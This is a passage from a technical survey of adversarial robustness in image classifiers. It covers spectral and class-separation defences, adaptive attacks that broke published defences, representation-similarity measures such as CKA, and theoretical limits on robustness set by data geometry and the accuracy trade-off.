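The perturbation makes this gap zero or negative, so the gap must have fallen by at least G(x). We can find the total fall by adding up the changes along the straight line from x to x + δ. If J is the Jacobian of the encoder, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the input, then

G(x) ≤ G(x) − G(x + δ) = −∫₀¹ (w_c − w_k)ᵀ J(x + tδ) δ dt

The norm ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the right side is at most ‖w_c − w_k‖ · ‖δ‖ times the largest value of ‖J‖ along the line. Rearranging, every successful δ of length R or less satisfies

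‖δ‖ ≥ [ G(x) / ‖w_c − w_k‖ ] / max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R of ‖J(x′)‖

For the nearest boundary, the bound is m(x)/L, where m(x) is the decoder margin and L is the encoder's local Lipschitz constant. This is the composed radius from the section on certificates. Yang and colleagues extended an earlier result by Hein and Andriushchenko, which treated the classifier as a whole, by separating the encoder from the head.

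Calculating the largest ‖J‖ in a ball is too slow for training, so they replace it with something cheaper. If no activation function has a slope above 1, ‖J‖ is at most the product of the largest singular values of the encoder's weight matrices. They then replace the product with a sum, which is easier to differentiate:

(γ/2) Σ σ_max(W_l)², summed over every layer except the head

The layer-by-layer limit holds at every input, so it covers the whole ball, but it can be very loose. Suppose one layer multiplies a vector's two coordinates by 2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Together they leave every vector unchanged, but the product of their largest singular values is 4.

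Power iteration finds the largest singular value, σ, of a layer's weight matrix W. It multiplies a vector v by W and normalises the result to get u, then multiplies u by Wᵀ and normalises again to update v. The gradient of the penalty for that layer is γσuvᵀ. The weights change slowly, so one iteration every 24 updates was enough for a ResNet-18. The researchers turned on the penalty only for the last 20% of training.

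### Why the spectral penalty leaves out the head

Yoshida and Miyato's earlier spectral penalty covers every layer. Yang and colleagues leave out the head because people who reuse a pretrained encoder discard its head and train a new one. Pretraining can limit L, but the margin depends on the new head, which is trained later.

Penalising the head can also make the penalty less effective, because shrinking all the weights of a bias-free head by the same factor doesn't change the margin. In an experiment with four training points, penalising every layer mostly shrank the head and hardly affected the encoder. Penalising only the encoder moved the decision boundary farther from the points.

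The encoder penalty has a similar loophole, because larger weights in the head can undo any shrinking of the representation. Yang and colleagues saw the head's weights grow when they penalised only the encoder. The penalty therefore helps only to the extent that training produces a different classifier instead of rescaling the old one.

They measured robustness with the Tangent Attack, which uses only the predicted labels to find the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, penalising the encoder increased the average distance to that image about as much as penalising all layers did, and clean accuracy rose slightly. When they pretrained the same network without labels, the gain was small.

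The clearest improvement came from transfer learning. The researchers pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, where every version reached about 96% clean accuracy. Adversarial distances were largest when they applied the penalty only during pretraining, and adding it during fine-tuning usually reduced them. These distances are upper bounds from a gradient-free attack, and the researchers leave a comparison with adversarial training to future work.

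### Separating the classes

Some defences arrange the representations so that each class forms a tight group far from the others. Mustafa and colleagues' 2019 method, which restricts where hidden activations may lie, gives each class k a learned centre c_k. In outline, it adds this penalty at several layers:

‖z − c_y‖ − average over j ≠ y of ( ‖z − c_j‖ + ‖c_y − c_j‖ )

Pang and colleagues (2020) instead fix the centres, all of length C, as far apart as possible and minimise ½‖z − c_y‖². With ten classes, neighbouring centres are about 1.49C apart. If the decoder picks the nearest centre, an image represented exactly at its own centre has a margin of about 0.75C.

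These losses give clean images a large margin m but don't limit S. Doubling C doubles both m and the distance between the representations of two images from different classes. The encoder then has to stretch the space between those images twice as much, so S/m doesn't necessarily improve.

These two defences are near the bottom of the RobustBench leaderboard, with almost no robustness. Pang and colleagues also combined their defence with adversarial training and reported 55.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. One AutoAttack component, which increases the standard cross-entropy loss, left the combined defence's accuracy at 57.07%. Another, which uses a ratio of score differences and targets one wrong class at a time, lowered it to 43.50%.

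In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke or substantially weakened thirteen published defences, including Pang and colleagues' method. Their creators had already tested nearly all of them against attacks they considered adaptive. The new attacks were simpler, and each had to be tailored to its defence. For Pang and colleagues' method, the main changes were a better attack objective and a different way of optimising it. The study also covers a defence that separates the classes at the network's output by giving each one a long binary code, and then chooses the class whose code is nearest to the output.

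Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training is too weak against the modified network, the network doesn't learn to resist stronger attacks. They conclude that a claim of improvement needs to be tested with strong attacks adapted to the defence, but they don't dismiss the underlying ideas as worthless.

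### Disentangling the representation

A related aim is to separate the information relevant to the class from everything else, so that an attacker gains nothing by changing the rest. The class-disentanglement method of Yang, Zhou and colleagues, described earlier for its measurements, is also a defence. If D(x) is the generator's reproduction of an image and x − D(x) is the remainder that the classifier has to label, the loss is in outline

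L(f(x − D(x)), y) + λ‖x − D(x)‖²

Wu and colleagues combined this defence with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the combination scored 74.4% under AutoAttack when the attacker couldn't access the separation step. When the attacker knew the whole system, it scored 32.5%, compared with 48.4% for ordinary adversarial training. This result agrees with the earlier finding that PGD mostly alters the class-relevant part of an image, which such a defence keeps.

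Feature matching can also defeat defences that detect attacks by comparing two parts of a representation. If the attacker copies the representation of another class closely enough, both parts indicate the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues found that feature matching defeats many detectors.

### Comparison with adversarial training

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, under AutoAttack at 8/255. Every network in it had some form of adversarial training.

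| Addition to the training | Term it mainly targets | With the addition | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty, Waseda and colleagues | Lower S | 49.0 | 42.4 |
| Latent adversarial training, Kumari and colleagues | Higher m | 49.1 | 44.0 |
| Adapter, Wu and colleagues | Lower S after the adapter | 51.6 | 48.4 |
| Fixed class centres, Pang and colleagues | Higher m | 43.5 | 44.0 |
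| Class disentanglement, Yang, Zhou and colleagues | Lower S | 32.5 | 48.4 |

The spectral penalty lowers an upper limit on S, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it in this way. A triplet loss, which pulls an attacked image's representation towards its own class and away from another, targets both S and m. In 2019, Mao and colleagues combined this loss with adversarial training and reached 47.41%.

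Three of the additions in the table beat their baselines by 3 to 7 points, but scores for ordinary adversarial training vary by more than that. Croce and Hein's comparison includes three networks trained without a representation penalty, which scored 44.04%, 49.25% and 53.42%. The networks have different architectures, and Rice and colleagues stopped training the best one early because robust accuracy on new images can fall if adversarial training continues for too long. A penalty that raises a score from 44% to 49% therefore still leaves it below the best score from adversarial training alone.

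The more convincing advantage is in clean accuracy. Waseda and colleagues' method and FARE both keep more of it than the adversarial training they were compared with, and FARE also works with existing decoders. Both methods still generate attacks during training. Of the defences here that trained without generating attacks and were tested against a strong attack at a standard budget, none kept more than a few per cent of its accuracy.

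## Comparing the representations of standard and robust networks

Adversarial training changes a network's encoder, but robust accuracy doesn't show how. To find out, researchers give a standard network and a robust one the same images and compare their representations. Subtracting one representation from the other doesn't work because separately trained networks have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. The usual measures are therefore designed to ignore certain differences, some of which can matter for classification.

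### Measures of similarity

The most common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let X hold one layer's representations of n images, with one row per image. Let Y hold the representations of the same images at another layer or in another network. After subtracting the mean from every column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is HSIC with a linear kernel, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For each layer, CKA in effect makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of images, then takes the cosine similarity of the two tables. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either representation changes nothing.

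CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which the representation varies most, whether or not the decoder uses them. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the decoder uses only the sign of the second. If an attack sets the second coordinate to zero for every image, the CKA between clean and attacked representations is 0.99995, even though the attack has removed all the information the decoder uses. If the attack instead reverses the sign of the second coordinate, every predicted label changes but the CKA is exactly 1, because reflections don't affect CKA.

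Researchers can also fit a linear probe to the frozen activations of each layer. The probe's accuracy measures how well a linear decoder could classify images from that layer. The network's own later layers may use different information, so a probe can classify an attacked image correctly when the network doesn't.

Nearest-neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images for which the clean version's representation is among the k clean representations closest to that of the attacked image. It does not use labels, and an image counts as recovered however far its representation has moved, provided fewer than k other clean representations are closer. It also depends on the sample size, since adding clean images can push the right one out of the nearest k.

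The most direct measure is the distance between g(x) and g(x + δ), usually divided by a typical distance between clean images. This measure ignores the direction of the movement and the decoder margin.

### Similarity from layer to layer

*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) uses CKA to compare every pair of layers in standard and robust networks. The networks are Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNets trained on two small subsets of ImageNet. The robust networks were trained using ten-step PGD at the usual ℓ∞ budgets.

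In the standard networks, the layers formed blocks, with high similarity inside each block and low similarity outside it. In the robust networks this pattern nearly disappeared, and even distant layers had similar representations. A larger training budget strengthened the effect, while making the network several times wider hardly changed it. The researchers conclude that the layers of robust networks are less specialised. They also found low similarity between a standard network and a robust one of the same architecture.

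They also compared the representations of clean and attacked images at each layer. In standard networks, CKA stayed high for up to the first third of the layers and fell to nearly zero by the last. In robust networks, it stayed high until about the last ten layers.

Cianfarani and colleagues go too far in describing the early layers as robust to attack even in standard networks. The later layers receive only what the early layers pass on, so the change in an early representation must already be enough to produce the wrong label. CKA stays high because that change is small compared with the differences between images. High similarity does not guarantee a stable label in a robust network either. The robust CIFAR-10 network had 87.6% accuracy on clean test images and 44.2% under attack, so the attack changed the label from right to wrong for at least 43% of the images.

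Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, found a similar pattern with a different method, t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a two-dimensional map while keeping close neighbours together as far as possible. They counted a clean image and its attacked version as overlapping if the two were closer on the map than the clean image was to the nearest clean image of another class. They tested two undefended CIFAR-10 networks, a Wide ResNet and one designed by evolutionary search, using a 100-step gradient attack.

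Nearly all pairs overlapped in the early layers of both networks. In the Wide ResNet, the overlap fell to almost zero in the last of its three groups of blocks, after the first block under an ℓ∞ attack and after the second under an ℓ2 attack. In the evolved network, the overlap dropped sharply at an early convolutional layer under the ℓ∞ attack, returned to nearly 100% a few layers later, and then fell to zero. If this isn't an artefact of the map, later layers can partly undo an earlier movement. However, t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve larger distances, and the study covers only one trained copy of each network. Valentim and colleagues failed to reproduce the Wide ResNet's results with retrained models.

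Adversarial training may have its main effect in a different layer from the one where an attack becomes visible. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compared the original CLIP with the FARE and TeCoA encoders. The first block of the robust encoders had very little similarity to any layer of the original. When the researchers cumulatively replaced the original's modules with robust ones, most of the benefit came from the initial stages. This is compatible with the high CKA in early layers under attack, because slightly reducing an early shift in the representation can prevent a much larger one later.

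CKA can also show when different layers change during training. Cianfarani and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network had 98.2% robust accuracy on its training images but 44.2% on test images, so it had badly overfitted. The representations in the first two groups of blocks were close to final after ten passes through the data. The later layers were still changing substantially after about 30 passes, when the loss on new attacked images began to rise. The researchers therefore suggest regularising the later layers more strongly.

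The researchers' explanation of transfer between networks is less convincing. Attacks made on a robust Wide ResNet left standard networks with 73% to 79% accuracy, and the CKA between the robust and standard networks on those images dropped immediately after the input layer. The researchers attribute the poor transfer to this difference. But standard and robust networks also have low similarity on clean images, so the drop may have little to do with the attack.

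### Similar representations with different labels

Jones and colleagues (2022) proposed that robust networks trained for the same task learn very similar representations, whatever their architecture. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this with CKA and three other measures, one of which compares each image's ten nearest neighbours. Its ImageNet experiments used seven architectures and ℓ2 training budgets from 0 to 3.

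More robust ImageNet networks had more similar representations just before the head on all four measures. But on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the nearest-neighbour measure was significantly correlated with robustness.

More similar representations also didn't lead to more similar labels. On ordinary ImageNet images, pairs of robust networks agreed on the label less often than pairs of standard ones. Lower accuracy explains part of this drop, because networks that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree. A ResNet-18 scored 69.8% with standard training and 53.1% when trained with a budget of 3. Agreement rose relative to the range that the accuracies allowed, but it remained far below the maximum possible. The three measures that consider the whole representation also gave slightly higher similarity for images on which the networks disagreed than for those on which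 they agreed.

Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the networks' heads. They froze the robust encoders and replaced the heads with new linear ones trained on clean images. With the new heads, most pairs agreed more often than either the robust or the standard networks had with their original heads, even though the new heads were less accurate. They suggest that the encoder settles late in training, which leaves the original head too little time to adapt. They recommend using similarity scores to explore networks and checking any conclusion with further experiments.

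### Turning a representation back into an image

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras et al., 2019) compared encoders by looking for different images with the same representation. It used feature matching without a tight limit on the pixel change, starting from a source image and taking 10,000 steps to match the representation of a target image.

The experiments compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 3, mainly on the nine-class version of ImageNet. The standard network had 98.0% accuracy on clean images and 4.7% under attack, while the robust one had 92.4% and 81.9%. For each network, a search changed a source image to bring its representation close to that of a target image. With the standard encoder, the resulting image usually still looked like the source, even though its representation was almost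 identical to the target's. With the robust encoder, it looked like the target, including when the search started from random noise and when the target belonged to a class the network had never seen.

When the researchers limited how much the pixels could change, a small change was still enough to match the target's representation closely in the standard encoder. In the robust encoder, a close match required a limit much larger than the one used in training. Adversarial training therefore affected the encoder well beyond the small perturbations it was trained on.

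Individual coordinates of the robust representation were also easier to interpret. Increasing one added a recognisable feature to the image, such as stripes or red limbs. Doing this with a standard encoder mostly produced patterns that people couldn't recognise.

Engstrom and colleagues call robust representations approximately invertible, but their experiment doesn't show that standard ones contain less information about the image. Other methods can reconstruct images from standard representations by adding assumptions about what natural images look like, or by training a generator. The experiment does confirm Sabour and colleagues' finding that a standard representation can change a lot without a visible change to the image. Engstrom and colleagues also compare their reconstructions with the target mostly by eye.

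Inverted images are useful for comparing networks because they contain mainly the features that one encoder responds to. When Klabunde and colleagues made such images with one network and showed them to another, the networks agreed on the label more often as robustness increased. Robust networks therefore seem to rely on more similar features than standard networks do, even though their labels for ordinary images can differ.

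### Attacks on one layer at a time

A classifier may label an attacked image of a dog as a car while a linear probe on an earlier layer still labels it as a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tested this on a ResNet-152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They trained a linear probe on each layer and attacked the full classifier with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Only the probes on the last few layers lost much accuracy, and only they gave the attacker's target class a higher probability.

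They also attacked individual probes. Each attack reduced the targeted probe's accuracy to zero and affected nearby layers, but mostly didn't affect distant ones. The layers fell roughly into early, middle and late groups, and an attack on one group usually didn't fool the others. The researchers call this adversarial layer decorrelation.

They built a defence on the idea that an attacker would have to fool several layers at once. The network receives each image at four resolutions, with random noise and shifts, and linear heads at several layers produce class scores. A rule called CrossMax combines the scores in three steps:

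1. Subtract each head's highest score from all its scores, so that no head can dominate.
2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score across the heads, so that no class can dominate because of one head.
3. Use the third-highest result for each class as its final score.

Without adversarial training, one such network had 53.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and a combination of three had 71.9%. Both figures come from only 128 test images.

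The layer experiments don't show that one image can't fool every layer, because each attack had only one target. An attacker who knows about the defence can aim at all the heads together. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, did this by replacing CrossMax with a simple average of the heads' scores. They attacked this substitute, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. They trained the defended networks with the released code and attacked 100 images with a budget of 8/255. Each row after PGD adds to the attack in the row above, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

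| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Attack the substitute | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Average gradients over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Most of the apparent robustness was therefore gradient masking caused by CrossMax and the random noise. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that perturbations in the first version of this evaluation could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit, because each stage of the attack measured its budget from the previous stage's output. The table comes from the corrected version. Fort correctly argues that the defence retains some robustness under properly limited attacks, but the remaining 11% to 14% is far below the original claim.

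The defence also shows that recognisable perturbations don't prove robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that a model is robust if its adversarial perturbations look meaningful to people. Attacks on their networks produced features of the target class, much as Engstrom and colleagues' robust encoder did, but the networks had little robustness.

### Accuracy and geometry in 48 small networks

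Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, report that accuracy and the stability of the representation can rank the same defences in opposite orders. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Each had two hidden layers, and the second produced a 64-dimensional representation. Three had standard training, and the other 45 covered every combination of three kinds of attack, five budgets and three random seeds.

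All three attacks take a single step using the gradient u of the loss with respect to the image:

- FGSM: ε·sign(u)
- ℓ2-scaled: ε·u/‖u‖₂
- ℓ∞-scaled: ε·u/‖u‖∞

The researchers first measured how much accuracy each network lost under the attack it had trained on. The ℓ∞-scaled networks were the most robust by this measure, losing 8.9 points at a budget of 16/255. The FGSM networks lost 18.6 points at the same budget, and the ℓ2-scaled networks lost 22.0 at a budget of 1.0.

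They then measured stability on 1,000 test images, using normalised displacement and the recovery of each clean image among ten neighbours. Averaged over all three attacks, the ℓ∞-scaled networks were the least stable of the defended ones:

| Budget | Displacement | Neighbour recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.095 | 0.77 |
| 16/255 | 0.153 | 0.55 |
| 32/255 | 0.233 | 0.30 |

The FGSM networks had the smallest displacement and the highest recovery, and the ℓ2-scaled networks were in between. The FGSM networks are ahead of the ℓ2-scaled ones in both rankings, so the rankings are not fully opposite. Only the position of the ℓ∞-scaled networks changes, from first to last.

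Differences in attack strength explain this change. Unlike FGSM, the ℓ∞-scaled attack moves only the pixel with the largest gradient by the full ε and the others by less. At ε = 16/255, the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbation was 1.33 for FGSM, 0.76 for the ℓ2-scaled attack and 0.32 for the ℓ∞-scaled attack. Even the undefended networks lost only 12.7 points under the ℓ∞-scaled attack, less than the FGSM networks lost under FGSM.

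The researchers acknowledge that the attacks differ in difficulty, and their full results allow a fairer comparison. These are the accuracies at the same budget in per cent:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | ℓ2-scaled | ℓ∞-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.3 | 29.6 | 43.0 | 76.6 |
| FGSM | 90.7 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 86.6 |
| ℓ2-scaled | 91.6 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 86.5 |
| ℓ∞-scaled | 90.9 | 53.1 | 58.9 | 82.1 |

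The ℓ∞-scaled networks are the least accurate of the defended networks under every attack, and they are also the worst by the geometric comparison. The ℓ2-scaled and ℓ∞-scaled attacks step in the same direction and differ mainly in step length, so the ℓ∞-scaled networks were trained against much shorter versions of essentially the same attack.

We can also compare FGSM at 8/255 with the ℓ∞-scaled attack at 32/255, since both change the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.65. Under FGSM, undefended networks lose 23.2 points and networks trained on FGSM lose 10.5. Under the ℓ∞-scaled attack, undefended networks lose 38.0 points and networks trained on that attack lose 17.3. Both kinds of training reduce the drop by about 55%, so neither defence has a clear advantage here.

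Even under the same attack, the changes in accuracy and geometry differ somewhat. Under FGSM at 32/255, the ℓ∞-scaled networks' accuracy loss was 16% smaller than the undefended networks', and their displacement was 28% smaller. For the FGSM networks, the reductions were 62% and 50%. A given reduction in displacement can therefore have quite different effects on accuracy, as we would expect if the decoder margins also differ.

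### Effects of the embedding and the single-step attacks

Ismalej and colleagues took their main measurements in a three-dimensional embedding instead of the original 64 dimensions. They used M-PHATE, which joins similar points in a graph and places them so that the distances reflect the graph's structure. It also links each clean point to its attacked version with weight exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance between them and σ is that network's average d. If the attack moved every point twice as far, d and σ would both double, so the weights of these links would not change.

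Most of the apparent loss of neighbours comes from reducing the points to three dimensions. For undefended networks under FGSM at 16/255, neighbour recovery fell from 0.874 in the original representation to 0.247 in the embedding. For ℓ∞-scaled networks under their own attack, it fell from 1.000 to 0.837.

The ranking of defences can also change. The study used maximum mean discrepancy as well, which measures how much the distribution of attacked points differs from that of clean points, without matching individual points. Under the ℓ2-scaled attack at the same budget, its squared value in the embedding was 0.0035 for the FGSM networks, 0.0038 for the ℓ2-scaled ones and 0.0042 for the ℓ∞-scaled ones. In the original representation, the order was reversed, with values of 0.0026, 0.0024 and 0.0022. These differences are about the same size as the variation between seeds, so neither order is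 reliable.

Single-step attacks are designed to increase the loss, so they may not find the largest movement of the representation. A network trained against them can also resist them without resisting PGD. The displacements are therefore only lower bounds on the encoder's sensitivity. Ismalej and colleagues note that their results cover only small networks on MNIST, and they plan to test larger ones.

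### Stable representations and stable labels

Displacement and neighbour recovery leave out the decoder margin, so neither can tell us whether a label will change.

The 2026 results prove that a stable neighbourhood doesn't guarantee a stable label. FGSM at 16/255 reduced the undefended networks' accuracy from 89.3% to 29.6%, so at least 59.7% of images went from a right label to a wrong one. But the clean version dropped out of the attacked image's ten nearest neighbours in the original representation for only 12.6% of images. At least 47% of images therefore kept their clean version as a neighbour and still lost their correct label. These images can't have moved far relative to the spacing between images, but they still crossed the decision boundary.

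A stable neighbourhood isn't necessary for a correct label either. Under the ℓ∞-scaled networks' own attack at 32/255, about 40% of images lost their clean neighbour in the embedding, but the networks labelled 74.1% of all images correctly. At least 14% of images therefore lost their clean neighbour and were still labelled correctly. This can happen when the decoder ignores a coordinate, as in the earlier example, because movement along that coordinate never changes the label.

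Comparing representations is better for locating a problem than for ranking defences. It can show at which layer an attack becomes visible, which layers overfit, or whether two networks disagree because of their encoders or their heads. Ranking defences requires testing every network against the same attacks, preferably at several budgets, because the ranking can change with the budget. In Hou and Liu's experiments on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained at 2/255 had higher accuracy than one trained at 8/255 under attacks of 2/255 (79.3% against 75.8%), but lower accuracy under attacks of 8/255 (28.7% against 43.1%).

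## Limits set by the data and by network size

On CIFAR-10, the most robust networks still mislabel about a quarter of images under adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255. Better training might eliminate these errors, but theorists have also asked whether the images themselves, or the number of parameters in a network, could make them unavoidable.

### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator D produces every image from a latent code with q entries, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. They also assume that D is smooth. In the simplest case it has a Lipschitz constant L, so moving the code by t moves the image by at most Lt. If no class contains more than half of the images, every classifier satisfies

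share of images whose label changes within distance η ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²)

For η = 2L, the share is at least 83%. Such a change can be small relative to the image. If L = 1 and pixel values are scaled so that images have the same average length as their codes, about √q, a change of 2L is 20% of an average image's length when q is 100 and 2% when q is 10,000.

The proof has four steps:

1. Pick a class i, and let A be the set of codes whose images get any other label. Write the probability of A as Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
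2. Enlarge A by adding every code within distance t of it. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the enlarged set has a probability of at least Φ(a + t).
3. The added codes all have label i but lie within t of a code with another label. Their probability is at least Φ(a + t) − Φ(a).
4. Add up these probabilities over all classes. Codes at distance t give images at most Lt apart, so replace t by η/L.

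With η = L, this gives at least 68% of images for two equally common classes and 89% for ten.

The isoperimetric inequality also explains why flat boundaries in the latent space are best. Of all sets with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when we expand it by a fixed distance, so a flat boundary leaves the fewest codes close to another label. Even so, when the boundary passes through the origin, a code's distance from it is the absolute value of a single normal variable, which is usually less than 1, however many entries the code has.

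Other boundaries can be much less robust. If q = 100 and a classifier labels the latent space like a checkerboard of unit cubes, at least 99% of codes are within 0.05 of the other label, compared with 4% for a flat boundary through the origin. The bound is exact for two classes separated by a flat boundary if D stretches every distance by exactly L. With three or more classes, the regions can't all be half-spaces, so the limit on robustness is somewhat stricter.

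If an encoder recovered the latent code exactly, the theorem would limit the decoder margin. For two equally common classes, the best decoder would be linear, with an average margin of 0.8 at any q. For other encoders, the theorem limits the encoder and decoder together. At a budget of 2L, at most 17% of images can meet the criterion S(x) < m(x).

Fawzi and colleagues compared the limit with real networks, using a generator with 100-entry codes. The table gives the change that is enough to alter the label of a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical length of a code or image:

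| Dataset and classifier | Latent code | Image, staying within the generator's range | Image, any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, theoretical limit | 1.6 | 36 | 36 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 0.66 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, theoretical limit | 1.6 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

In the latent space, the robustness of these networks is within a factor of about two to five of the limit. For unrestricted pixel changes on CIFAR-10, the limit is 50 times what the adversarially trained network withstood and 500 times what the standard network withstood. The theorem therefore allows far more robustness than these networks had and doesn't explain why they were so fragile.

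Under the theorem, every change of label also counts as a failure, even if the new image belongs to another class. The theorem applies to the labels that people give too. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if small changes don't fool people, a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space can't be a good model of natural images.

### Classes that occupy little volume

A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues needs no generator. It treats images as points in a cube whose d coordinates are pixel values from 0 to 1. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate it with a correction. If a classifier assigns a class less than half of the cube, the share of that class that it mislabels, or that an attacker can make it mislabel with an ℓ2 change of ε, is at least

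1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class, which is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the cube. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 would then be enough for 85% of images.

Real classes are not spread evenly. A class confined to a volume V has a U of at least 1/V, which can make the bound negative. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) turns this observation into two conditions on the data.

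The necessary condition concerns volume. Scale the images to fit in a ball of radius 1, and suppose some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most ρ at an ℓ2 budget of ε. Then at least one class has a share 1 − ρ of its images inside a set of volume at most

C · exp(−dε)

where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that label. If K classes are equally common, this is true of every class, with Kρ in place of ρ. The reason is that a robustly classified image must lie at least ε inside its region, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. If we scale CIFAR-10 so that the longest possible image has length 1, the budget of 0.5 becomes 0.009. The robust interior then has at most about a trillionth of the region's volume.

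The sufficient condition requires the classes' sets to be separated as well as small, because two classes could occupy the same small set. If each class has a share 1 − ρ of its images in its own set, and at most a share γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then there is a classifier with an adversarial risk of at most ρ + γ. It gives label k to everything within ε of the set for class k, after removing the overlaps.

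An example from Pal and colleagues shows how this avoids the earlier theorems. On a high-dimensional sphere, class 1 lies within 0.1 of a point P, at distances spread evenly from 0 to 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, so nearly all of it is about a quarter-turn away from P. The density of class 1 has no upper limit, so the bound on its vulnerability is useless. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates the classes, and a perturbation of 0.01 can change the label of only about 10% of class 1 and almost none of class 2.

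Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volumes of real image classes by fitting each class inside the smallest box aligned with its main directions of variation. For 32 by 32 photographs of vegetable seeds, the average volume was about e^(−0.80d), or e^(−2458). With classes this small, Shafahi and colleagues' bound is negative for any change shorter than about 28, and the whole cube is only 55 from corner to corner. For 96 by 96 photographs, the coefficient rose from 0.80 to 2.91. Some of this rise is probably an artefact of having too few distinct images. Each class had at least 30,000 images, but these were mostly modified copies, and the space has 27,648 dimensions.

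Fawzi and colleagues' limit applies even when the images occupy a tiny volume. The images from a Lipschitz generator with 100-entry codes have zero volume in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional pixel space, yet the theorem still covers them. Because the codes form one connected space, the generator must produce images between any two classes, and most of its images lie close to a class boundary. Whether robust classification is possible therefore depends mainly on the distance between classes rather than their volume.

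Higher resolution made attacks easier when measured by the change per pixel. Going from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images fell about sixfold for food photographs and more than twentyfold for AI-generated images sorted by generator. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total ℓ2 length of the change grew by factors of about 2.6 and 1.3 respectively, compared with about sixfold for the ℓ2 length of an image itself. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

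These volumes describe pixels. For representations, Emmanouilidis and colleagues give conditions that can be checked if each class is Gaussian. The relevant separation between representations is more than twice the encoder sensitivity, since an attack can move images of both classes. Defences that pushed class centres apart failed, which showed that separating the clean representations is not enough by itself.

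### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Even a well-trained network may have to give up clean accuracy to become robust. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task where this trade-off is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of many other features is a normal variable with mean ηy and variance 1, so it predicts y only very weakly by itself.

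The average of 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift the mean to −0.03y, which reduces this accuracy to 0.1%. The same attack hardly affects the strong feature, which is 1 away from zero.

No classifier can avoid the problem. After the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, while the strong feature usually still points to the true label. A robust classifier must follow the strong feature in these cases. But the same combination occurs in clean data whenever the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier should then follow the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this task. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust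 accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

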